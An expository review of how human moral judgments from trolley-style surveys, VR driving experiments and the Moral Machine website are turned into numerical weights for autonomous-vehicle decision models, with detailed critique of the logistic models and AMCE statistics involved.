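# Using human moral judgments as numerical inputs for autonomous vehicle decision models

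## Why a vehicle's decision model needs numbers, and why people are asked for them

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), software rather than a human driver chooses the path and speed. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, notes that AVs already operate in some US cities. An AV may sometimes face a dilemma, where every available action harms someone or something and the choice decides who bears the harm. Some researchers propose to settle such choices with numbers derived from human judgments. They present people with traffic dilemmas, record what they choose, and use those choices to estimate how much each feature of a victim should count.

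*Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) describes a car that cannot stop in time to avoid an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old woman. The car will kill both if it holds its course, only the girl if it swerves left, and only the woman if it swerves right. There is good reason to swerve, but the software must choose a direction, either by ranking one death as worse than the other or by picking at random. Picking at random is also a policy, because it gives the two lives equal weight.

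### A choice written in advance

Lin's case descends from the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by the idea, even though the numbers are the same. The trolley problem is to explain this difference. Foot's answer was that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would injure someone to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

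Unlike the tram driver, an engineer who programs a car decides before the emergency happens. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that a car's behaviour in a crash follows logic that someone wrote months or years earlier. A startled driver who swerves the wrong way usually escapes blame, because nobody can deliberate in a second. Lin concludes that because the programmer has time to deliberate, they are responsible for a better decision than the driver's reflex. In an interview on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Lin called deciding in advance "pre-scripting the accident".

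A programmed choice is also repeated, because the same algorithm may run in millions of cars. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) points out that a situation that is very unlikely for any one car is then likely to occur somewhere in the fleet, and any bias in the code will affect the choice every time it does.

In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) adds that the tram driver knows for certain what lies on each track, while a car has only estimates of what might happen and how bad it would be. Philosophy teachers also tell students to leave legal responsibility out of the problem, but a manufacturer can't ignore it.

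*‘That’s just weird’*, a study of expert opinion, reports that researchers still disagree about whether AVs will ever meet dilemmas of this kind. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana and Rahmani (2025) argue that trolley-like scenarios rarely apply to real AV decisions, and they focus instead on everyday conflicts between safety, efficiency and traffic rules. Goodall answers the hope that good engineering will abolish crashes with the example of a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by the queue, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The example shows that a perfect car can crash, but not that it will have a choice of victims.

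A vehicle also needs numbers for ordinary driving. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argues that any manoeuvre that moves risk from one person to another, such as crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room, is an ethical decision. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, separates dilemmas of unavoidable harm from those of normal driving, such as how heavily to brake, and defends using trolley cases to think about AVs. According to Nyholm, Keeling's reason is that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law, and help people work out their priorities even if no car ever meets one. Even if this is right, priorities worked out for cases where death is certain must still be applied to small risks, and a ranking alone is not enough for that.

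### Where general principles run out

A short list of ranked principles can settle many cases. Goodall suggests some that most people would accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users have priority. But these principles don't determine a choice when both paths lead to similar injuries, and they lead to a poor one when the probabilities of the outcomes differ greatly.

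Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do when it must either kill a dog with near certainty or take a 5% risk of injuring a human. Read strictly, the principle "protect people before animals" makes any risk to a person, even one in a million, outweigh the certain death of the dog, so a car following it could hardly ever brake for a dog with another vehicle behind it. Read more loosely, the principle lets the car impose some risk on a person but doesn't specify how much. To set that limit, somebody has to decide how many times worse a human injury is than a dog's death. If the answer is twenty, the two options are equally bad, because 5% of twenty is one. The car should hit the dog if the number is higher and take the risk if it is lower.

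Writing more rules does not solve this problem. Goodall describes an AV on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, hoping the bus driver corrects. The right choice may depend on whether the bus is empty or carries one passenger or three, and on whether they are children. Each of these details calls for another rule. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, argue that a system of fixed categories will miss some combinations of circumstances, draw arbitrary boundaries between them, or grow too large for anyone to comprehend.

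A single instruction to minimise harm also needs numbers. In Goodall's formulation, the software multiplies the severity of each possible outcome of a path by its probability and adds up the results, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Sensors and prediction models can supply the probabilities, but no sensor measures severity. Insurance costs could serve as a rough measure, but the car would then steer into the cheaper of two vehicles, or into a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Lin concludes that science and engineering cannot discover these values, so people have to stipulate them and, ideally, agree on them.

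### Utility, weights and the logistic function

Goodall's severity total is a utility function with the sign reversed. A utility function is a formula that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the software can select the option with the highest one. A weight is the number that fixes how much one feature of an outcome, such as a victim's age, counts in the formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that only two features matter, the number of people the car strikes and how many of them are children:

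utility = −(3 × people struck) − (1 × children struck)

A car might score each path by subtracting 3 points for every person it would hit and 1 more for every child, then take the path with the higher score. Path A, which hits two adults, scores −6. Path B, which hits one child, scores −4, so the car takes path B. If the extra weight on children is 4 instead of 1, path B scores −7 and the car hits the two adults. Both versions count a child for more than an adult, but the car's choice depends on how much more.

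Where would a 1 or a 4 come from? People do not apply formulas when they face a dilemma. They disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A statistical model of their choices therefore predicts a probability, and the usual device for this is the logistic function:

probability of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of B − utility of A))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. When the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 in favour of B gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. As the difference grows, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

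Researchers use this function in reverse to estimate the weights from the choices they observe. In a choice between one adult and one child, the weight on people cancels out, leaving only the weight on children. If respondents spare the child in 73% of such choices, that weight is 1. If they spare the child in 98%, it is 4. Those are the two weights in the example above, so the difference between 73% and 98% in a survey would determine whether the car hits one child or two adults. Logistic regression is the statistical method that estimates weights for many features at once, by finding the set that makes the recorded choices most probable.

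*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) is a recent large-scale example. It uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged what an AV should do in pictured dilemmas. With a model of the same logistic family, the paper gives each of 137 countries its own list of 24 weights and then treats each country as a voter. In a new dilemma, a country votes for whichever outcome has the higher weighted sum. The votes don't reflect the model's probabilities, so a country whose weights imply a 51% preference casts the same vote as one whose weights imply 99%.

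Answers must fit the formula, so experimenters use forced choice, a question format that offers only two harmful outcomes and no neutral answer. In the 2017 driving experiment, for instance, participants could change lanes but not brake. The format produces clean data, but a respondent who thinks a victim's age should not count has no way to say so, and whatever this person picks is still used to calculate the weight on age.

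### The proposal, and what it is not

Researchers ask the public for weights, rather than leaving philosophers or engineers to set them, partly because philosophers have not agreed on a theory that would supply them. Goodall adds that people often judge cases well without being able to state the rule they follow. He compares ethics to machine translation, where programs that learned from examples outperformed those that used rules written by experts. As Nyholm explains, the Moral Machine team has a more political reason. The team argues that AVs could save many lives, but only if people use them, and that people may refuse cars whose behaviour in a crash they find unacceptable.

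Acceptance is hard to measure. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that participants morally preferred AVs that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, but showed no comparable wish to buy one. They also disapproved of regulations that would require such cars. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose among these opinions.

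Experts can supply weights too. Goodall describes the Metric of Evil, a model for military decisions whose developers adjusted its weights until its output matched the ratings of an expert panel. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some authors now favour a "hybrid" method, which combines lay intuitions with expert judgment.

Sütfeld and colleagues state the proposal most carefully in their 2018 reply to a critic. Higher-order rules, from law or ethical theory, fix the direction of a preference, and measured human choices supply initial values for its size. In the case of the dog, a rule puts people before animals, and the experiment suggests whether the factor is nearer to twenty or to two thousand. These values can be revised later because each weight in a logistic model has a plain meaning, so a regulator or engineer can inspect it, change it, or remove it if the law forbids its use.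 Goodall had suggested something close to this in 2014, with agreed rules first and a numerical safety metric for the cases the rules leave open. As a starting point for the metric, he named the value-of-life estimates that doctors use to choose transplant recipients.

Copying human behaviour is a different and much bolder idea. Sütfeld's group rejects it in the reply, but came closer to it in their 2017 paper, where they argued that models of ethics for self-driving cars should aim to match human decisions made in the same context. Goodall illustrates the problem with plain imitation. A driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision of his own, and a program trained on enough recordings of drivers could learn to do the same.

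### From what people choose to what a car should do

A descriptive claim states what people do or prefer, such as "respondents spared the child in 73% of cases," while a normative claim states what ought to be done, such as "cars ought to spare the child." Descriptive claims cannot establish a normative one without a further premise, for example that cars ought to do what most people prefer, or that a policy the public rejects will cause more deaths than it prevents. Such a premise may well be right, but it needs its own defence, which a larger survey does not provide. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary on the driving experiment of the same title, Keeling (2017) disputes this inference from descriptive to normative claims.

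Using human choices to guide a vehicle can go wrong in measurement, modelling or justification, and one recent project had difficulties with all three. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) showed raters pairs of simulated manoeuvres and asked which was more ethically appropriate. They fitted a logistic model to the answers and trained a simulated car to score well on it, with the learned preferences making up 70% of the reward and fixed safety constraints the other 30%. The car's actions matched those that would minimise pedestrian casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, the car chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had favoured, over minimising casualties.

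The measurement was thin because there were only two raters, both from a college population, and the team declines to generalise from them. The modelling is harder to judge. The car performed substantially better when the team removed the human feedback and trained it directly on the simulator's own reward, so the problem lay somewhere in the feedback. But this comparison doesn't show whether the cause was what the raters valued or a model that fitted their answers badly. The control condition helps little, because the right answer was always to keep to the lane, and a program that ignored its input would also have passed. The question of justification would remain even if a million raters had taken part and the model had fitted their answers perfectly. The team would then have known that people admire a car that sacrifices itself, but would still have had to decide whether to build one that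 does so with a passenger inside.

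## Estimating a value-of-life scale from choices in a virtual car

In a 2017 driving experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues measured and modelled the choices of about a hundred people, rather than two raters. They tested whether a value-of-life model can predict what drivers do. Such a model gives each possible victim or obstacle one number and predicts a choice from the difference between two numbers.

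### Two lanes and a wall of fog

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a car heading down a suburban road. Fog hid the road ahead until two obstacles came into view, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, and the screen went black just before the collision. The team varied the car's speed and the distance of the fog to give participants four seconds to decide in one block of trials and one second in another.

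The 17 obstacles were inanimate objects, animals, single humans, and groups of humans and animals. An empty lane was an eighteenth option, which makes 153 possible pairs. Long sessions in a headset can cause nausea, so each person drove only nine trials per condition and saw a small fraction of the pairs. The team pooled everyone's choices and ignored differences between people.

Most of the 105 participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The team excluded one who misunderstood the task and three whose choices contradicted the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. Excluding people because they contradict a model raises its measured accuracy, though excluding three out of 105 can raise it by three percentage points at most. The remaining 101 supplied 909 trials per condition, about six for each pair.

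### Three models of the same choices

The team fitted three logistic regressions. In each, the logistic function turns a sum, X, into the probability that a driver takes the left lane, and so hits whatever stands there. The higher X is, the more likely the left lane. The models differ in how they build X:

- Pairing model: X = (c × pair coefficient) + (s × starting-lane coefficient) + lane bias
- Obstacle model: X = value of right obstacle − value of left obstacle + (s × starting-lane coefficient) + lane bias
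- Cluster model: X = value of right category − value of left category + (s × starting-lane coefficient) + lane bias

The pairing model has a separate coefficient for every pair, such as boy against woman, and c is +1 or −1 depending on which of the two stands on the left. Each coefficient reflects how often people chose one over the other, and no obstacle has a value of its own. With 153 pairs and two lane terms, the model has 155 parameters. The obstacle model, which is the value-of-life model proper, has 20 parameters, made up of 18 values and the same two lane terms. The cluster model has seven, the two lane terms and one value for each of five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, humans and groups). The team found these categories with a procedure that merges obstacles people spared about equally often. In the four-second condition, the resulting categories matched the everyday ones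 exactly.

The two lane terms capture tendencies unrelated to the obstacles. Lane bias is a constant preference for the left or right lane. In the starting-lane term, s is +1 if the car starts on the left and −1 if it starts on the right, so the term's coefficient measures any tendency to stay in the starting lane or leave it.

In the four-second condition, the obstacle model assigned the boy a value of 2.76 and the man a value of 2.12. If the lane terms are ignored, the logistic function converts the difference of 0.64 into a 65.5% chance of saving the boy. The predictions depend only on differences between values, so adding 10 to every value would not change them. This becomes a problem once a vehicle has to multiply the values by crash probabilities.

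A model with more parameters always fits the recorded choices more closely, partly because it also fits their accidents. The team guarded against this in two ways. In cross-validation, they split the trials into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They also calculated the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

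BIC = misfit + (number of parameters × natural logarithm of the number of trials)

The misfit is −2 times the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to people's choices. With 909 trials, each parameter adds about 6.8 points.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 s | Accuracy, 1 s | BIC, 4 s | BIC, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% | 1,349 | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% | 557 | 771 |
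| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% | 497 | 691 |

At four seconds, the pairing model had the smallest misfit, about 293 points against 421 for the obstacle model and 450 for the cluster model, but the penalty for its parameters was 1,056 points. It also predicted new trials worse than the other two models, because six trials per pair are too few to separate a preference from chance. Giving each obstacle its own value, rather than one value per category, reduced the misfit by 29 points but added 89 points to the parameter penalty. In cross-validation, the separate values produced four more correct predictions out of 909.

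The team had expected distinctions within categories, such as a victim's age, to matter, but rejected this hypothesis when the cluster model scored better. The rejection depends as much on the size of the dataset as on the drivers' preferences. If people make such distinctions, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the penalty per parameter hardly grows. The team still expected more data to show an effect of age.

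### What 91% accuracy shows

Most of the 153 pairs set members of different categories against each other, such as a person and an object. One pair in nine includes the empty lane. People largely agree on such choices, so any model that ranks people above animals and animals above objects will predict them well. The cluster model gives a boy, a man and a woman the same value, yet it is practically as accurate as the obstacle model. The overall accuracy is therefore no evidence for the gap of 0.64 between boy and man, or for any other difference within a category.

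The values for men and women show how fragile these differences are. The obstacle model put the man at 2.12 and the woman at 1.79, which implies a 58.2% chance of saving the man. In the five trials that set a man directly against a woman, drivers hit the man four times. If the model were right, there would still be about a 10% chance of drivers hitting the man at least four times in five, so these trials do not refute it. But the model estimates a man's value from every trial with a man in it, and most of those set him against something other than a woman, so a few input errors in those trials can outweigh all five direct choices.

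A follow-up study, *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), used mostly human obstacles. Participants showed a clear preference for sparing women, saving them in about 60% of cases, whereas a car using the 2017 values would have favoured men.

The pairing model also produced a cycle, ranking the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No single scale can reproduce this, because any scale that puts the goat above the boar and the boar above the deer also puts the goat above the deer. However, the cycle is based on about 18 trials, and one would appear by chance a quarter of the time if people valued the three animals equally.

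Pooling choices can also produce a cycle even when each driver's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of drivers rank the animals goat, boar, deer, another third rank them boar, deer, goat, and the rest rank them deer, goat, boar. Two thirds then prefer the goat to the boar, two thirds prefer the boar to the deer, and two thirds prefer the deer to the goat. Nine trials per person were too few to distinguish such a cycle from one caused by chance or by drivers whose own preferences are cyclic.

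### Staying in lane

The starting-lane term improved the cluster model at four seconds. The team interpreted it as an omission bias, a reluctance to switch lanes. Its size was 0.47, so a driver facing two equally valued obstacles stays in lane about 62% of the time. However, the paper prints the coefficient with a minus sign, which under the printed formula would mean a tendency to leave the lane. Anyone using the number in software would have to resolve this discrepancy first. Lane bias was only 0.15, and the model did better without it. By contrast, *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a simulator study with 31 undergraduates, found a preference for steering right.

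An omission bias of this size hardly matters when the choice is between a person and an object, but it does when both obstacles are people. As a rough illustration, combining the bias with the gap of 0.64 between boy and man makes the starting lane matter almost as much as the victim's age. The driver then spares the boy with a probability of 75% if the car starts in the man's lane, and 54% if it starts in the boy's lane.

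Whoever puts these values into a vehicle must decide whether to keep the term. It may reflect a moral view that steering into someone is worse than failing to steer away, or it may reflect only hesitation, and the coefficient looks the same either way. The estimate is also unstable. In the 2019 follow-up, it was 1.4 in one study, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.6, and 0.6 in a second, where the interval included zero.

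A Swedish survey suggests that the reluctance can be much larger when people judge a car's programming. *Should it stay, or swerve?*, by Habla, Kataria and colleagues, described a car that either drives into a fallen rock, killing its passengers, or swerves and kills pedestrians. When nobody was to blame and all were adults, the average respondent accepted the death of the first pedestrian only if it saved about four passengers. Beyond that threshold, one passenger counted about as much as one pedestrian. A model that only assigns a value to each person would miss the threshold. The survey doesn't show whether the extra reluctance is about swerving or about killing someone outside the car, because the scenario always combines the two.

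### One second to decide

Drivers have no reason to hit an obstacle when the other lane is empty, so doing so is a mistake. They made this mistake in 2.8% of empty-lane trials with four seconds to decide and in 12.0% with one second. Each condition had roughly a hundred such trials, so these rates represent about three and twelve mistakes. The omission bias disappeared at one second, and drivers were as likely to steer into the wrong lane as to remain in it. If they had simply reacted too late, they would have stayed in their starting lane more often.

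Under time pressure, the range of the obstacle values also halved. A logistic coefficient reflects how consistently people choose as well as how strongly they feel, so this does not show that hurried drivers cared half as much. Suppose the true gap between two obstacles is 4, so that drivers spare the more valued one 98% of the time. If they then press the wrong key in 12% of trials, they spare it only 87% of the time, and logistic regression returns a gap of 1.9. The same error rate reduces a gap of 0.64 only to 0.48. Errors therefore shrink large gaps most. In the experiment, the empty lane and the groups, at the two ends of the scale, did move closer to their neighbours, but the team could not tell whether errors explained the whole change.

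In their 2018 reply to Keeling, Sütfeld and colleagues described the results at one and four seconds as qualitatively similar, and took this as a sign that time pressure did not change how people decided. The 2017 analysis only partly supports this, because a statistical test favoured separate coefficients for the two conditions (p = 0.037) and the omission bias appeared in only one of them.

Later experiments suggest that four seconds is enough for simple choices. The 2019 follow-up found no systematic difference between about four seconds and unlimited time, whereas windows of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the effect of a victim's age. In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020), 32 drivers had two seconds to respond in poor visibility. Of those who had to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, only 43% spared the five, according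 to a review, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025). But only 62.5% avoided the five even when the alternative path was clear. Many drivers were evidently unable to act on any preference, so the 43% figure does not show that they rejected saving the greater number.

Sütfeld's team concluded that under high time pressure, decisions by an algorithm can be largely preferable to human ones. The error rates support leaving the choice to software, but they don't establish which values it should use. Using values estimated from one-second choices would make the drivers' mistakes part of the car's decision model.

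### Group size, age and the driver's own life

A companion experiment at the same university compared one factor at a time. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, analysed the choices of 189 drivers who had four seconds to decide. All the victims were male figures. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, published more detailed percentages for the same drivers.

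With one man in one lane and two, four or six in the other, only 7, 12 and 7 of the 189 drivers, respectively, hit the larger group. Most drivers also drove onto a sidewalk and hit one man there to spare a group on the road. 85% did so for a group of two and about 92% for larger groups. If each additional person added a fixed amount of weight, drivers should have hit six people far less often than two, but the rate was the same, and it was close to the rate of plain mistakes in the 2017 experiment. These choices therefore show that drivers gave more weight to more lives, but they can't be used to estimate how much weight each additional life added.

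The results on age differ sharply from the earlier scale. About 90% of drivers spared a child rather than a standing man, a gap of 2.2 on the logistic scale. In the obstacle model, the gap between boy and man was 0.64. The virtual figures and the participants differed, but the headset model and decision time were the same. Much of the difference probably comes from asking the question directly, 189 times, instead of inferring the answer from trials that mostly involved something else.

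The published percentages rank the people consistently, with the child first, then the kneeling man, the standing man and the old man, but the distances between them do not fit a single scale. Drivers spared a kneeling man rather than a standing one in 62% of trials, a gap of 0.49 on a logistic scale, and a standing man rather than an old man in 72%, a gap of 0.94. Gaps on a single scale must add up, so drivers should have spared the kneeling man over the old man 81% of the time, but they did so 67% of the time. One possible reason is that drivers spared the kneeling man because he seemed easier to injure, an advantage that would shrink against an old man, who is also frail. The distances matter if a car has to weigh groups or risks against each other, but the ranking is enough to choose between two certain deaths.

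In another set of trials, drivers could save a group only by driving off a cliff. About 52% did so to save two people, 63% to save four, and roughly 70% to save five, six or seven. Faulhaber and colleagues found that the pooled choices best fit a switch to self-sacrifice between four and five people, as if a driver valued their own life a little more than the lives of four others.

Hardly any individual driver behaved like this. Bergmann and colleagues report that 39% always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, 17% switched at some group size, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Only seven people (3.7%) switched between groups of four and five. Some drivers may also not have been weighing their own life against other lives. They said afterwards that the car, at 36 km/h, was too slow to kill anybody, so they thought they were choosing between injuring the group and dying by driving off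 the cliff.

### A forerunner that counted life-years

Faulhaber and colleagues suggested that drivers might be weighing years of healthy life rather than lives. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2003), in *Are Some Lives More Valuable?*, had already tested a similar idea with a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes. They analysed answers from 1,382 Swedes, each of whom made seven choices between pairs of road-safety projects. The projects differed in how many people they would save, from one to ten, how old those people were, and whether they were pedestrians or drivers. They fitted a probit regression, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

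Because the survey varied the number of people, it shows how many people of one kind counted as much as one person of another. Saving one ten-year-old pedestrian counted as much as saving 3.3 pedestrians aged seventy. The 2017 driving experiment cannot provide such a ratio for single victims because participants never had to choose between one boy and several men. Its values of 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man therefore do not mean that a boy is worth 1.3 men.

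Respondents gave the young more weight than the old, but by less than the difference in their remaining years of life would imply. A ten-year-old in Sweden could expect about five times as many further years as a seventy-year-old. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson showed that the pattern fits valuing lives by their remaining years, with each future year worth a few per cent less than the one before. Respondents also valued drivers between a tenth and a third less than pedestrians of the same age, a difference that remaining years cannot explain. The two economists did not propose that policy should necessarily apply these values, because many philosophers and politicians would reject the assumption that only outcomes matter.

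Other surveys had produced very different rates. In 1997, Johannesson and Johansson found that respondents judged saving one thirty-year-old equivalent to saving 41 people aged seventy. In the Swedish road-safety survey, the figure for pedestrians was about two. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspected that the earlier method was partly responsible, since each person answered only one question. Someone with a single chance to express the belief that the young should have priority may choose the young person whatever the numbers are.

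## What the averages of the Moral Machine experiment measure

The Moral Machine website gave each visitor thirteen choices per session instead of one, and it reached far more people than the Swedish surveys or the driving experiments. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues condensed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories into nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE is the average change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, taken over all the other features shown. It is not a weight that an engineer could copy into a utility function, although it resembles one.

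### Thirteen dilemmas and nine factors

A visitor sees two pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other group. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture, and has no option to treat the two groups equally.

A full session contains one random dilemma and two on each of six features: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also varies three circumstances: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. These nine factors allow about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

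*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models simulate human answers, gives an example dilemma. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a barrier, it kills its passengers, a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. This fits the Moral Machine website's rule for age dilemmas, which matches every younger character with an older one of the same sex. The girl is matched with the woman in the car, the woman on the crossing with the elderly woman, and the boy with the elderly man. "Young" here only means younger than the matched character, so a grown woman can be in either group.

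In the dilemmas about number, one side has the same characters as the other plus up to four more. A visitor might choose between a man and a man with a girl. But a car needs weights for choices like two men or one girl, which only the random dilemma could include.

### How the team calculated the effects

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the AMCE in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. Conjoint experiments are choice surveys like the Swedish one on road safety, and researchers call the options, such as two election candidates, profiles. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE in two steps. One attribute of a profile changes while everything else stays fixed, and the resulting change in the probability of being chosen is then averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. In the Moral Machine, a profile is a group of characters with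 its circumstances, and visitors "choose" a group by sparing it. For age, the formula is:

AMCE of age = sum over all s of p(s) × [P(spared | younger, s) − P(spared | older, s)]

Here s stands for one combination of the other features in the dilemma, and p(s) is the share of dilemmas with that combination.

The AMCE for age was 0.49. An age dilemma always sets a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. From the largest effect to the smallest, visitors favoured:

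1. humans over pets
2. larger groups over smaller ones
3. the young over the old (0.49)
4. pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally
5. executives over homeless people
6. the fit over the large
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving (0.06)

The team also ranked individual characters, using random dilemmas with a lone character on one side. Visitors spared a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman most often. They spared a dog, a criminal and a cat least often, and spared the criminal less often than the dog. A lone girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's, and a lone cat's was 0.16 lower.

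### Why 0.49 is not a weight

A weight in a utility function stays the same whatever else is in the dilemma, but an AMCE is a difference in probability, so its size depends on how close the choice already was. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone follows the logistic model and that being a child has a weight of 1. If two groups are otherwise equal, replacing an adult in one group with a child raises that group's chance of survival from 50% to 73%, an effect of 0.23. If the group is already 4 points of utility behind, the same replacement raises its chance from 1.8% to 4.7%, an effect of 0.03. With the same weight of 1, the AMCE would be 0.13 in an experiment with equal numbers of close and lopsided dilemmas, and 0.21 in one with nine close dilemmas for every lopsided one.

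In the Moral Machine results, the preference for humans over pets was the strongest of the nine effects, above 0.49, yet replacing a lone adult with a cat lowered the chance of survival by only 0.16. Visitors presumably valued cats the same in both calculations, but the dilemmas differed. A species dilemma pits humans against an equal number of pets. In a random dilemma, the lone character may face several others, and then often dies whether it is a cat or a person.

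A different mix of dilemmas could also change how the effects rank. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides, such as young against young, but excluded them from the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of species, age, fitness, gender and status, raise the effects of the three circumstances, and leave the effect of number unchanged.

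The effect of age would halve because a young group survives 74.5% of the time against an old one but 50% of the time against another young one, which averages about 62%. An old group would survive about 38% of the time, so the effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.245. Sparing more lives would then have the largest effect, and crossing legally would probably overtake age, since its effect is roughly between 0.25 and 0.45 in most countries. The ranking would change even though people's preferences had stayed the same. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects to the AMCE because it mixes preferences with such compositional effects, and proposes measuring preferences separately with the average component preference.

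The website showed crossings without signals more often than the others, and the team reweighted the answers so that legal, illegal and unsignalled crossings counted equally. The team did not base this equal mix on real traffic. In *Conjoint Controversy*, a talk on the use of AMCEs in election research, Imai (2020) warns against using uniform distributions without a justification. The choice of mix matters less if features do not interact, meaning that a change in one has the same effect on the probability whatever the others are. This condition is hard to satisfy because, as the example of the child shows, even a fixed weight produces interactions once the logistic function turns it into probabilities.

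The nine effects also come from different dilemmas. The team estimated the effect of lawfulness only from dilemmas between pedestrians crossing legally and pedestrians crossing illegally, and compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals. They considered the nine effects comparable, and the effects do share a scale, since each is a difference in probability. But *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of hiring, notes that differences between such effects are not marginal rates of substitution, which means they do not show how much of one thing people would give up for another. The effect of age is about eight times that of staying on course, but this does not justify giving age eight times the weight in a utility function.

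Researchers still use the nine averages as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the same nine averages (AMCEs) for each language model and measures their distance from the human ones. The distance is informative only if the models faced the same mix of dilemmas as the visitors. Even a distance of zero would not prove that a model makes the same trade-offs as people in individual cases.

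### When the average opposes the majority

An AMCE can favour one group of victims even though most people would rather spare the other. Suppose a car must hit one of two people, each with a random gender (A or B) and a random age (young or old). Sixty per cent of voters decide by age, and spare A over B only if the ages are the same. The other forty per cent decide by gender first and spare B. If the two people are identical, everyone chooses at random.

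For the sixty per cent, gender matters only in the half of cases where the ages match. In those cases, a person of gender A always survives against a B and half the time against another A, so 75% of the time overall. A person of gender B survives 25% of the time. The difference of 0.50 applies to half of the cases, so the effect is +0.25 for A. For the forty per cent, gender matters whatever the ages are, so the effect is −0.50. The AMCE is the average over all voters:

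(0.6 × 0.25) − (0.4 × 0.50) = −0.05

The result favours B although most voters prefer A. The minority has more influence per head because gender decides more of its choices.

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik established this property in *What Do We Learn About Voter Preferences From Conjoint Experiments?* They showed that the AMCE combines preferences like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. Imai reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care more about party and prefer the man within each party. Two care more about gender and prefer women. If every candidate runs against every other, the men win three of the four contests against women. But across all contests the women receive 16 votes and the men 14, so the AMCE for being a man is −1/15.

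Hainmueller, Hopkins, Yamamoto and a colleague accepted the mathematics but defended the AMCE as the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's share of the vote, which many election researchers want to know. According to Imai, the two sides agree on what the AMCE is but disagree on whether it is useful for studying elections. Its use for vehicles is a separate matter. There may be good reason to give strong preferences more influence than weak ones, but a designer who read −0.05 as "the public would rather spare B" would be wrong about six voters in ten.

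The website's design limits the problem. Its gender dilemmas match every female character with her male counterpart, such as a girl with a boy or a female doctor with a male one, so respondents cannot choose by age instead of gender. Under this design, the sixty per cent in the example would always spare A and the forty per cent would always spare B. The AMCE would be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20, and its sign would match the majority's preference.

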